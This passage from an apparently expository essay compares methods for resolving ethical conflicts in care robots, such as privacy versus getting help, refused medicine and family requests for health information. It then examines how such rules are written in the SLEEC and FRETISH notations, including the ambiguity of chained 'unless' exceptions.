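The undressed woman has not consented to video either, so the same reasoning would leave the robot with a voice call, which works well if she can talk but not if she is choking. European law makes an exception for vital interests, but it would help her only if the developers had encoded it and the robot could recognise that it applied.

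The Brescia ranking orders requirements by their source, not by how much is at stake. A consent form that expired yesterday could therefore override a device rule that would have brought help. Borboni and colleagues could place medical-device law in the top tier because it also demands safety, but the ranking would not settle which of two conflicting laws in the same tier prevails. In another of their examples, a poor network connection interrupts a session and the software reschedules it by putting safety above continuity, a ranking of values that the seven tiers do not provide.

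A fixed order of priority works best for setting outer limits. No clinical protocol or family preference should permit something the law forbids outright, and a robot should not have to re-evaluate this rule repeatedly.

### Numerical weights

A third method scores each option against each principle, multiplies the scores by weights and chooses the option with the highest total. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a program that combines a connectionist network with utilitarianism and a theory of moral duties. Its decisions matched the analysis of expert ethicists in health cases. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit) uses machine learning to estimate the weights, so a designer need not guess them. It starts from the philosophical view that reasons of different strengths together determine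 whether an act is required, forbidden or permissible.

The scores below are invented for the test case. Each runs from 0 to 10, and the two weights add up to 1.

| Option | Help | Privacy | Total if help weighs 0.65 | Total if help weighs 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 9 | 2 | 6.55 | **6.90** |
| Voice | 6 | 8 | **6.70** | 6.60 |
| No call | 1 | 10 | 4.15 | 3.70 |

Raising one weight from 0.65 to 0.70 changes the choice from voice to video, because the tipping point is two-thirds. It is hard to imagine a group that could justify choosing 0.65 over 0.70. A small change in a score can also change the choice. At a weight of 0.65, video wins if the woman is hard of hearing and the help score for voice drops from 6 to 5.

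The arithmetic is still useful as a check. With these scores, a voice call scores higher than no call whenever the weight on help is above about 0.29, so people who disagree widely about privacy can still agree that the robot should call someone. They can then focus on whether the call should use voice or video.

Adding up separate scores also leaves out how one reason can change the force of another, a point that Townsend and colleagues take from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. For example, if the woman has asked for video, being seen is hardly a loss of privacy, because she has controlled who sees her. Separate scores would add points for her consent but still subtract points for the exposure.

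Adding up scores also lets many small gains outweigh a serious wrong. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please ten thousand shareholders. For the total to come out against jailing him, the violation of his autonomy would have to score about −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. Similarly, if new support workers could learn from watching the video link, a simple sum would count their training as a reason to show them the undressed woman.

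### A principle learned from ethicists' verdicts

To avoid choosing weights directly, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, ask ethicists which of two actions is better in particular cases. A program then looks for a principle that fits all the verdicts. Their paper *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* applies this method to a robot that must choose whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse, when a patient refuses medicine.

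Each action gets a whole number for every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates the duty. In one case, keeping quiet scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for respecting autonomy, and notifying scores +1 and −1. The ethicist judges that notifying is better. Subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives +2 for preventing harm and −2 for respecting autonomy, and the program stores these differences as an example.

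The program described in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) learns by inductive logic programming. It starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle no longer covers any choice the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes a choice the ethicist approved, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

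For medicine, the program arrived at a principle with three clauses. The robot should notify the overseer if any one of these holds:

- notifying is at least one degree better at preventing harm
- notifying is at least three degrees better at benefiting the patient
- notifying is at most one degree worse for autonomy, at most one degree worse for harm and at most three degrees worse for benefit.

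If missing a tablet would only slightly reduce the patient's comfort, the robot does not notify anyone, because the gain is too small and the loss of autonomy too large. A developer can trace each clause to the cases it is based on, but cannot do this with a weight that someone simply picked. Anderson and Anderson also report an earlier proof that simple weights cannot capture how these duties interact.

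An ethicist might apply the method to the undressed woman by judging two cases. In the first, she is crying but can explain what is wrong. Video prevents no more harm than voice and reduces her privacy by two degrees, so the ethicist chooses voice. In the second, she cannot speak. Video is now three degrees better than voice at preventing harm, for the same loss of privacy, so the ethicist chooses video.

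The method would produce two clauses from these verdicts. Under the first, an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better at preventing harm. Under the second, an action is preferable if it is at most one degree worse for privacy and at most two degrees worse at preventing harm. Suppose she can speak only faintly, and video is one degree better than voice at preventing harm. Video is then preferable under the first clause and voice under the second, so the principle ranks the calls equally and the robot may make either. Both original verdicts were sensible, but they did not cover this intermediate case. More cases would narrow such gaps, but someone would have to think of them.

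Anderson and Anderson tested the principles by putting 28 dilemmas to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances (88%). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and without that person the figure is 95 of 112 (85%). The result shows that the program can reproduce a fairly common professional view, but it is weaker evidence about new cases because the program had learned from about 60% of the dilemmas. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

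Hooker and Kim object that the method depends on intuition, which can be swayed by irrelevant details. They cite evidence that professional ethicists are not much better at resisting this than other people. They also ask what a robot should do when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines should not make such decisions, but Hooker and Kim point out that making no choice is itself a choice. In the test case, a robot that leaves the question open does not place the call.

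### Asking her

Under the medication rules that Townsend and colleagues published in 2025, the robot only carries out choices that stakeholders made beforehand, so it does not ask the woman what she wants.

ALMI comes closer, because it checks whether a person on the floor agrees to a call for help. Calinescu and colleagues also say that a care robot should normally ask for the user's consent before calling in a human operator. The dressing robot might tell the woman that she sounds upset and offer to call the team without letting them see her. If she accepts, the support worker can ask whether it would help to look. She then decides about her own body in the moment, based on things the rule writers could not have known, such as whether she likes the person on duty.

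Asking is least reliable with the people who most need help. A woman being choked by her collar cannot answer, and even ten seconds of questions would take too long. Someone frightened may say yes to end the questions, or no because she has misheard. So the robot needs a default for silence and for answers it cannot understand, and stakeholders must choose it by some other method.

### Where the methods disagree

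The table applies each method described above to three versions of the case. In the third, the woman is upset but speaks clearly and tells the robot not to call anyone.

| Method | Crying, can explain | Cannot speak | Says "don't call anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered exceptions | Voice | Video | Voice, unless the group added an exception for refusal |
| Fixed precedence | Voice | Voice, unless the developers encoded the vital-interests exception | No call, if her consent was the only legal ground |
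| Weights (help at 0.65) | Voice | Video, because voice now scores much lower for help | Voice, because her refusal has no score |
| Learned principle | Voice | Video | Voice, because no training case included a refusal |
| Asking | Whatever she chooses | Depends on the default | No call |

All five methods handle the case of the crying woman acceptably. In the last column, three of them would override a clear refusal only because nobody had accounted for refusals. A group could fix these three, but it would first have to notice the omission.

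The methods also work better together. Law can set the outer limits. Within these, the robot should ask the user when she can answer in time and follow ordered exceptions when she cannot. Weights and learned principles are more useful in group discussions, where they show exactly what people disagree about, than in the robot. A user can understand and refuse a rule such as "we will look at you only if you cannot speak" much more easily than a weight of 0.65.

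Under this combination, the robot normally makes a voice call when the user is undressed. It uses video if she asks for it, or if she cannot answer and the team needs to see her, unless she ruled this out when the agency installed the robot.

### Refusing clothes or medicine

Suppose a man with mild dementia pushes away the shirt a care robot is helping him put on. Townsend and colleagues treat withheld assent as a sufficient reason for a robot not to dress someone, but add that preventing harm may take priority if the situation changes. The man may be cold or expecting visitors. He may also dislike the shirt, and the robot cannot tell whether he is able to weigh the decision. Under English law, neither his diagnosis nor an unwise choice is enough on its own to show that he lacks capacity.

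The robot can avoid much of the difficulty by deciding separately whether to touch him and whether to tell someone. If he resists being dressed, it should stop pulling in every case, even when it is unsure of his capacity, because forcing clothes onto him could injure him and would frighten almost anyone. When it is unsure, it should involve a person who can talk to him. An unnecessary message to a carer takes away some of his privacy, but nobody can undo a forced dose or a struggle over a sleeve. The more doubtful his capacity and the greater the danger, the sooner the robot should tell someone.

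The robot can also take other steps before telling anyone. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scores the actions of an elder-care robot against seven duties. In its example, warning the user reduces autonomy by one degree and notifying someone reduces it by two. The two actions score the same on the other duties, so the robot has a reason to warn first unless the delay is dangerous. With the shirt, the robot could offer a different garment or a blanket, come back in twenty minutes, and tell a carer only if he was still undressed and getting cold.

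There is often less time to resolve a conflict over medicine. In a scenario that Anderson and Anderson describe, a resident is busy talking and puts off a tablet that would make him more comfortable. The robot accepts this, but later reminds him again because a doctor has said that he will soon be in much pain without the tablet. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains the problem, and when he still doesn't agree, it informs a nurse. It never tries to give him the tablet. This is a better model than the rules that Townsend and colleagues propose, under which a robot administers critical medicine despite a refusal.

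Their limit of ten refusals in a row for non-critical medicine has the opposite fault, because it ignores how often the user takes the medicine. A user who refuses every dose would reach the limit in a little over three days for a tablet taken three times a day, but in ten weeks for a weekly tablet. A pharmacist could instead set a time limit for each medicine.

A resident who wanted to keep his refusal private may still feel betrayed if the robot notifies a nurse. Anderson and Anderson score the notification as a loss of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because the nurse's knowledge does not by itself stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do. In their view, autonomy is at risk only if the notification has a consequence, such as losing a privilege, and even then the patient may have agreed to it on admission. Their definition of autonomy is too narrow for care robots, because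 the undressed woman could reasonably object to a video call even though it would not stop her from doing anything.

Their proposal to get agreement in advance is more helpful. While nobody doubts his capacity, the man can decide which refusals the robot should report and to whom. Hooker and Kim require staff to discuss the consequences with him, not just hand him papers, and he must have a realistic alternative to agreeing. If the care home accepts only residents who sign, his signature is weak evidence that he agreed freely. An earlier agreement determines only who will come and talk to him, and does not entitle anyone to force medicine on him later.

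Anderson and Anderson's earlier work on treatment decisions produced a principle that seems to fit such cases. As Hooker and Kim report it, a health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. But a robot would first have to know whether the decision was fully autonomous, which is uncertain in these cases. Anderson and Anderson also regard reconsidering treatment as too ethically sensitive to be a likely job for a machine.

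### A daughter asks about her father

When a daughter asks the robot whether her father has fallen this week, the robot can usually wait for his permission before answering, as the confidentiality rule from Townsend and colleagues requires. The main difficulty is how the robot should refuse without it.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a care-home robot that people ask to fetch things, including residents' medical records. It argues that the robot should "intelligently disobey" a request with harmful implications and suggest another solution where it can. It also notes that explaining a refusal may reveal something private about a resident.

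If a care robot tells a man's daughter "no falls" after a good week but declines to answer after a bad one, she will soon work out that a refusal means he fell. The robot must therefore decide whether to answer based on the kind of information and who is asking, never on what the record contains. Unless her father has given permission, it should give her the same answer every week, for example that it does not pass on health information but can ask him to ring her. This answer also avoids telling her that he has specifically refused permission.

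The five methods differ here. Weights are a poor choice because a large enough benefit would always outweigh his privacy, and a worried daughter who arranges his care has a great deal to gain from the answer. Borboni and colleagues link each set of data to a purpose, give people access according to their role, and log every access. That would stop a supplier from reading a fall record for marketing. But "daughter" is too broad a role, because a man may want one daughter to know everything and another to know nothing. He may also be happy to share records of his falls but not of his crying.

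When a woman asks a care robot about a man's falls, it is usually best for the robot to ask him, out of her hearing, whether it may tell her. Asking in front of her puts pressure on him and suggests that there is something to tell. He should be able to permit one answer without permitting all later ones.

If he may no longer be able to decide, the robot should pass his daughter's request to the person responsible for his care, who can consider what he used to share with her and why she wants to know. If he fell ten minutes ago, getting him help comes first. The robot can alert the support team without telling his daughter, and a person can then decide whether to ring her. An emergency is a reason to inform people who can help, which may include her if she lives next door.

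### The calm user and the distressed user

Under the published curtains rule, an undressed woman who has thought about the neighbour and doesn't mind being seen can get her curtains opened only if she becomes upset enough. This gives her a reason to shout. It also disadvantages people who express little distress, perhaps because Parkinson's disease has stiffened their faces or because they were brought up not to make a fuss. Townsend and colleagues did not test whether users would learn to shout to get what they want.

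Their defence is that the psychological harm of refusing her now outweighs the harm of the exposure. A human carer might well give way at the same point. Her distress can also show how much she cares about what is at stake, which the robot did not know when she first asked.

This defence would be sound if the robot could only refuse or obey, because it would be cruel to keep refusing a woman in tears. But the robot caused this harm by refusing, and it could have asked her how much she cared. The exception also ignores the cause of the distress, so the robot obeys a woman panicking about a caught sleeve, even though she is probably less able to think about the neighbour than a calm woman would be.

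*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different version of the rule. If the user is undressed and distressed, the robot warns her and opens the curtains. She learns from the warning that people may see her, but the rule doesn't require the robot to wait for her reply. If she is calm, the robot still refuses and explains why, although a calm user could make better use of a warning.

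Under a better rule, the robot would warn everyone who is undressed and then wait for an answer. An example from Hooker and Kim helps explain why this respects the woman. A man plans to cross the road once no cars are coming. If he steps out without noticing a car, a passer-by who pulls him back does not interfere with his plan, because he never planned to walk in front of one. Similarly, the woman may have wanted the curtains open only if nobody would see her, and the robot can find out by asking.

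| The undressed user | Published rule | Warning and question |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, knows about the neighbour | Robot refuses | Robot opens the curtains when she confirms |
| Calm, has forgotten she is undressed | Robot refuses and says why | Robot tells her, and she can change her mind |
| Upset because the robot refused | Robot opens the curtains | She has had no refusal to be upset about |
| Upset about a caught sleeve | Robot opens the curtains without a warning | Robot stops pulling, asks what is wrong, then asks about the curtains |

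A user who tires of being asked could record a preference in advance, such as "open the curtains whenever I ask". This suits someone whose window faces a field, but it may stop suiting her if builders put up scaffolding outside. The robot should therefore ask again from time to time and let her cancel the preference by saying so.

Switching off the lights can also remove the conflict at night, an exception that Townsend and colleagues mention. It helps much less in daylight, particularly if she is standing at the window. She is also more likely to trip over half-removed trousers in the dark, and the robot's cameras may lose track of her arms, so the robot should stop dressing her until the lights are back on.

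None of these alternatives is enough for a user who cannot understand the warning. Her "yes" may be only a polite reply to being spoken to. The people responsible for her care would have to decide what the robot does at her window, based on what they know of how she lived before. If she always kept the bedroom curtains closed until she had dressed, the robot should do the same.

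## Writing a rule so that it has one meaning

If a woman's carers agree that her robot should keep the bedroom curtains closed until she has dressed, an engineer still has to find out whether a dressing gown counts as dressed and how soon after she dresses the robot should open the curtains. Because a robot applies the meanings its developers gave the words, rule writers use restricted languages in which each keyword has a fixed meaning. Researchers have still given "unless" two meanings, and whether a patient at risk sees a nurse can depend on which one is used.

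### The SLEEC language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, present a language for SLEEC rules and apply it to a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. Its rules read almost like English. Calinescu and colleagues write ALMI's meal-time rule like this:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
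unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

Names that begin with a capital letter refer to events, which happen at an instant, and names that begin with a small letter refer to measures. A measure's value can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale (*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines exactly when a robot keeps a rule. The definition uses traces, which are time-ordered lists of moments, each with its time, the events that occur and the value of every measure. In `InformUser within 10 minutes`, the ten minutes is a deadline, so the robot satisfies the rule if InformUser occurs at the trigger or at any moment in the next ten minutes. In `not InformUser within 10 minutes`, it is the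 length of a ban, so the robot satisfies the rule if InformUser does not occur at all in that period.

ALMI's rule for a user on the floor bans an emergency call for four minutes if the user does not assent. After that, the robot may call, but the rule requires a call only if the robot registers a new HumanOnFloor event. Developers who meant "wait four minutes and then call" would have to add the call to the rule.

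Another keyword, "otherwise", adds a fallback for a missed deadline. With `WakeUser within 5 minutes otherwise AlertNurse`, the robot alerts the nurse if it has not woken the user after five minutes.

### The curtains rule, line by line

The curtains rule that came out of the five-stage method could look like this in the SLEEC language:

```
when OpenCurtainsRequest then OpenCurtains within 2 minutes
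unless underDressed then not OpenCurtains within 2 minutes
unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtains within 2 minutes
```

The first line contains the trigger and the default response. The English version has no time limit, so the translator has to choose one, here two minutes. Feng and colleagues treat a missing limit as zero, so without one the robot would have to open the curtains at the instant of the request.

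The "underDressed" line needs the ban after "then". Without it, the rule would stop applying whenever the user was undressed, and a robot that opened the curtains anyway would not break the rule. "Unless" does not forbid the action by itself, though many people expect it to. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will miss it if she is there. But the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then attend remotely, so the suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning.

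The last line restores the default for a highly distressed user. The English rule also has the robot explain a refusal. In the grammar that Feng and colleagues use, each response names only one event, so the explanation needs its own rule:

```
when OpenCurtainsRequest and underDressed and not highlyDistressed
then ExplainRefusal within 10 seconds
```

A ban that lasts too long can also conflict with a later request. Suppose it lasted ten minutes, and the user put on a dress after three minutes and asked again. The robot would have to open the curtains within two minutes, but the ban would still forbid it. If the ban lasts only two minutes, the robot can wait for it to end and still meet the new deadline.

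The robot reads these measures only when the trigger occurs. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of being asked, unless the user is underdressed. If a woman asks at 8:00 in her dressing gown and takes it off at 8:10, a robot that has not yet acted must still open the curtains by 8:30. A shorter limit makes this less likely. Developers could prevent it by making the trigger the moment just before the robot moves the curtains, so that it checks her clothing then.

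### Two readings of "unless"

When a rule has two exceptions, it may also be unclear what the robot should do if only the second applies. In the curtains rule, this happens when the user is highly distressed but fully dressed.

Under what may be called the last-exception reading, the last defeater whose condition is true decides the response. Calinescu and colleagues read rules this way, as do Feng and colleagues, who group the clauses from the left, as ((open unless undressed) unless distressed). The software can therefore check for distress first, and needs to check for undress only if the user is not distressed.

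Under the nested reading, a defeater counts only if every defeater before it is also true. Troquard and colleagues group the clauses from the right, as open unless (undressed, in which case refuse unless (distressed, in which case open)). Distress then matters only if the user is undressed. With *a* for "the user asks", *u* for "undressed" and *d* for "highly distressed", the two readings of the curtains rule are:

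```
Last exception:   a and d              -> open
                  a and u and not d    -> refuse and explain
                  a and not u and not d -> open

Nested:           a and not u          -> open
                  a and u and not d    -> refuse and explain
                  a and u and d        -> open
```

The last-exception reading is better supported as the meaning of the SLEEC language itself. Getir Yaman and colleagues gave the language a formal semantics in tock-CSP, a process notation that treats the passing of time as an event. Several of them also worked on the papers by Feng and by Calinescu, which adopt that reading. Troquard and colleagues were translating English rules into classical logic, and they mention the other grouping in a footnote as a possible alternative.

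We can't tell from the original curtains rule which reading was intended, because under both readings the robot opens the curtains for a dressed, distressed user. The two readings lead to different actions in the version by Casadei and colleagues, where the robot responds to distress by warning the user and then opening the curtains.

| Undressed | Highly distressed | Last-exception reading | Nested reading |
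|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open | Open |
| Yes | No | Refuse and explain | Refuse and explain |
| Yes | Yes | Warn and open | Warn and open |
| No | Yes | Warn and open | Open |

Under the last-exception reading, the robot in the bottom row warns a fully dressed woman, presumably that people may see her undressed. Casadei and colleagues give two inconsistent answers for this case. In their prose, the active clause is the last one whose condition holds, so the robot would warn her. But their formula makes a clause active only if all the earlier conditions hold too, so the robot would open the curtains without warning her. A programmer working from the prose and a tester working from the formula would disagree about whether the robot had passed its test.

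The scope for disagreement grows quickly as writers add exceptions. The readings are guaranteed to lead to the same clause only when no condition is true or the true conditions form an unbroken run from the start of the list. With *n* exceptions, that covers *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false conditions, which is three out of four for two exceptions and four out of eight for three.

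### The mealtime rule

The rehabilitation robot that De Sanctis and colleagues describe looks after patients with diabetes, for whom a late meal can be dangerous. If a patient is not ready at mealtime, the robot reminds them to eat. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them within five minutes or else alerts a nurse.
2. If the patient is in REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
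3. If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), the robot alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues say the last clause takes priority over the others. But the template that turns their rules into executable code follows Troquard and colleagues, and applies a clause only if all the earlier conditions are true. Nobody can be awake and in REM sleep at the same time, so six situations are possible.

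| Patient | At risk of hypoglycaemia | Last-exception reading | Nested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | No | Remind | Remind |
| Awake | Yes | **Alert nurse** | **Remind** |
| Asleep, not in REM | No | Wake gently | Wake gently |
| Asleep, not in REM | Yes | **Alert nurse** | **Wake gently** |
| In REM sleep | No | Let sleep, inform nurse | Let sleep, inform nurse |
| In REM sleep | Yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

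Under the nested reading, the hypoglycaemia clause applies only to patients in REM sleep. An awake patient whose blood sugar is falling gets a reminder to eat, and if they are too confused to act on it, the rule does not require the robot to call a nurse. The robot may still call one, because it can separately alert staff to abnormal smartwatch readings. But a nurse who read the rule in English would probably think it covered this patient.

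De Sanctis and colleagues defend the nested order for a different rule, about patients who stop exercising. The robot first encourages a patient who has done too few repetitions, then asks what they want, and suspends the session and alerts a nurse only if they also have a physical problem. This order keeps the robot from calling a nurse for someone who merely lacks motivation. The defence is reasonable for a patient who stops early, but it does not cover one who finishes every repetition and hurts a shoulder on the last. Under the nested reading, the condition about too few repetitions is false, so the robot follows the default and shows the next exercise after a minute's rest.

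The nested reading is sometimes better, as in the rule for delivering meals. The robot brings the planned meal by default. If the patient wants something outside the diet, the robot explains why they should keep to the diet and still brings the planned meal. If the patient's exercise results allow it, or the patient is particularly distressed, the robot brings a different approved food. Under the last-exception reading, a distressed patient would get a different food even if they were looking forward to the planned meal. The nested reading avoids this because it allows a substitute only when the patient wants something outside the diet.

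Working through the combinations can also expose mistakes unrelated to the two readings. In the rule for starting a training session, the robot asks a patient who cares about privacy whether it may leave the door open in a warm room, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Under either reading, the rule as printed would prevent the robot from ever asking for the first time.

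### Rules that both readings treat alike

Writers can avoid the ambiguity by making each exception's condition include the conditions of the exceptions before it. In the curtains rule, they would replace "unless highlyDistressed" with "unless underDressed and highlyDistressed". Whenever the new condition is true, underDressed is also true, so the same clause applies under both readings.

This method preserves the nested meaning, which is wrong for hypoglycaemia. The writers should move hypoglycaemia risk from the list of exceptions to a separate rule, under which the robot alerts a nurse at mealtime whenever the patient is at risk. The two remaining exceptions cause no trouble, because a patient in REM sleep is always asleep. A separate rule also allows the robot to both remind the patient to eat and alert the nurse. It should do both when a patient with low blood sugar is awake, because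 the patient needs to eat, but under neither reading of the published rule would it do both.

Before relying on a tool, a rule writer can test which reading it uses. The writer enters a rule with two exceptions, each with a different response, and then makes only the later exception's condition true.

### Replacing "unless" with "if" and "else"

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) would drop "unless" altogether. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine interpreted "*p* unless *q*" as "*p* or *q*", allowing both to be true, but they object that a chain of such clauses is ambiguous. "Open the curtains unless she is undressed unless she is distressed" could mean that the curtains open, she is undressed, or she is distressed, with at least one of these being true. It could also mean that the robot must open the curtains unless she is undressed, and must also open them unless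 she is distressed. If she is undressed but calm, a robot that keeps the curtains closed satisfies the first reading but violates the second, because only distress would excuse it from the second demand.

The objection is strongest when "unless" is used on its own. On Quine's interpretation, "open the curtains unless she is undressed" is equivalent to "she is undressed unless the curtains open". Troquard and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry, but point out that it disappears once a rule uses "in which case" to state what to do if the exception applies. Their translation is unambiguous, though some readers may expect a different one.

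Assadi and Inverardi rewrite the curtains rule as a series of if-else conditions. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise, it leaves them closed if she is not highly distressed and opens them if she is. This has the same meaning as the nested reading. A programmer who checked for distress first could write the last-exception reading just as clearly. The if-else form does not settle which meaning is right, but a programmer using it has to choose one, and a reviewer can see the choice.

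Assadi and Inverardi's general template needs care, because it seems to keep the original rule's conditions in their original order. If the first condition is only that the user has asked for the curtains to be open, the robot opens them for everyone who asks and never checks the exceptions. Their worked example avoids this by checking first whether the user is dressed.

### Conditions that hold by degree

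Even a clearly structured rule depends on words such as "undressed" and "highly distressed", which describe matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

In their example, the user gives each kind of garment a value for how much it contributes to being dressed. A top counts 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, nightwear 0.8, a dress 1, and socks or a hat 0.1. The software adds the highest value from each category, so a second pair of socks makes no difference. If the user sets a threshold of 0.8, she counts as dressed in a shirt and trousers (0.9) but not in trousers and socks (0.6).

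This lets a user whose culture or taste differs from the engineer's decide what "undressed" means. It works less well for a dressing robot than for one that only controls the curtains, because the calculation counts garments rather than measuring how much of the body they cover. For example, a dress still bunched round the user's neck would score 1.

For distress, the software uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It judges how well each reading fits a label such as "medium" or "high", then applies rules that link combinations of labels to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule's weight is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds. The final score is the weighted average:

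*D* = (sum of each rule's distress value × its weight) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Suppose the rules for medium distress have a total weight of 0.55 and those for high distress 0.45. The score is then 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635, which Assadi and Inverardi use as their example of high distress. Their robot opens an undressed user's curtains whenever the score exceeds 0.6, the point above which they say high distress dominates. But the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.65, so in this calculation the robot would treat the user as highly distressed even though the rules for medium distress have more weight.

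The choice of readings is a more serious problem, because a fever can raise body temperature and heart rate when the user isn't upset, and a user who is weeping quietly may have a normal pulse. The case study is only a calculation, so it provides no evidence that the score reflects what users feel. Fuzzy logic also doesn't remove the sharp boundary, because the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, and it treats scores of 0.59 and 0.61 differently. But it does let a user or carer see the boundary and ask for a different one.

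### FRETISH and the dressing hazards

FRETISH is an alternative notation that comes with FRET, a requirements tool developed by NASA. A FRETISH requirement has up to seven parts in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The robot's explanation of its refusal to open the curtains might read:

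```
Upon open_requested & undressed & !highly_distressed
Robot shall within 10 seconds satisfy refusal_explained
```

Here "&" means "and", and "!" means "not". The format doesn't support an ordered list of exceptions, so the writer states the circumstances for each response. This avoids the dispute about chained exceptions, but one SLEEC rule may become several requirements that someone has to keep consistent.

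*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses FRETISH for a dressing robot. It starts with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which three of its authors had helped derive from an earlier hazard analysis. That analysis covered errors people might make during dressing, and what would happen if any part of the robot's system failed to act, acted when it should not, acted too early or too late, or produced a wrong value.

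Two researchers translated the requirements over ten weeks. An expert on robot dressing and an expert on FRET checked every result, and the researchers spent about ten hours with the dressing expert clarifying vague wording. The resulting 117 distinct requirements covered all 146 originals. The total fell because different hazards sometimes required the same behaviour, even though the researchers also split some requirements that contained several demands.

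One original requirement, for a user who gets in the robot's way, combined tracking the user, a warning at a boundary and an emergency stop. The researchers split it into three. One of the three requires the robot to pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision is possible, and it was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing. The researchers kept the links to both hazards so that anyone who later wants to change the requirement can see why it exists.

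Two requirements with different meanings can be translated into the same formula. One English requirement is that the robot listen for the user's voice while it gives spoken feedback. Another is that it stop speaking when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH requirement, which covers only what the robot does after it detects speech. A robot that never listened could satisfy this requirement, even though it would not respond to a user who said "stop, that hurts".

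### Putting numbers on vague words

FRETISH forced the researchers to replace words like "timely" with numbers. They based these on the dressing expert's experience of laboratory experiments.

| English requirement | FRETISH version | What the formal version still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Take corrective action in a timely manner | Within 30 seconds | Half a minute's delay, even if a collar is tight |
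| Detect possible collisions with high accuracy | Immediately, with a probability of at least 0.9 | Missing one possible collision in ten |
| Stop immediately on losing track of the user | At the same time step | The time that a real arm takes to stop |

"Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five ticks of the system's clock in another. Few users would accept a robot that misses one possible collision in ten, but they could not have objected to "high accuracy" because the phrase doesn't commit the developers to any particular level. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that a well-formed requirement can still be wrong. Someone has to decide whether 30 seconds and an accuracy of 0.9 are good enough, and the people the robot dresses should have a say.

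Of the study's 117 requirements for dressing, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", together 70.1%. The "immediately" requirements mostly concern reactions, such as stopping when the robot loses track of the user. The "before" requirements put steps in order, such as checking that the robot has found the right garment before it confirms this. Only ten set a deadline with "within". Privacy rules could use the same forms, for example by requiring the robot to close the curtains before it removes any clothing.

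### One requirement in temporal logic

FRET translates each requirement into temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what happens over time. The requirement for timely corrective action is:

```
Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall
within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied
```

With "needed" for the condition and "done" for the response, the translation is:

```
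G((!needed & X needed) -> X(F[0,30] done))
& (needed -> F[0,30] done)
```

G means "at every moment", X means "at the next moment", and F[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". The arrow means "if … then". Under the top line, whenever no correction is needed at one moment but one is needed at the next, the robot must make it within 30 seconds of that next moment. The bottom line covers a robot that already needs to make a correction when it starts, since there is no earlier moment from which to detect a change.

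In the translated rule, the 30 seconds start only when the need arises and do not restart while it continues, which is not clear from the English. If a sleeve catches and the robot tugs it once without freeing it, the tug counts as a corrective action and satisfies the requirement, although the user is still stuck. Developers who want the robot to keep trying, or to call someone, have to write that separately.

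### Contradictions in the dressing requirements

FRET can also check whether any robot could satisfy a set of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues found a contradiction among the communication requirements for confirming spoken commands. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever the command is ambiguous or there is a risk. Two others require it to use more than one channel, such as speech and a touch screen, before confirming a command that is incomplete or drowned out by background noise. If a user gives a risky command in a noisy room, the robot can't confirm it immediately and also check another channel first.

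The researchers proposed that the robot always use several channels before confirming in ambiguous or risky situations. They ran the check again after this change but did not report the result. The dressing expert had missed the contradiction during review, which suggests that careful reading is not enough to find such contradictions.

The checker also found problems at startup in four of the six groups, because the requirements did not fully specify the robot's initial state. In the safety group, it crashed on one set of related requirements and timed out on two others. The checker ignores probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues also checked each group separately, so a safety requirement could still contradict a communication requirement undetected.

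### What a hazard analysis finds and misses

A hazard analysis goes through a task step by step, so it finds practical failures that people discussing principles might overlook. For example, one dressing requirement is that if a user asks for a garment she is already wearing, the robot tells her so. Another is that if a garment will not move, the robot must pause, tell the user and ask for her input before it continues.

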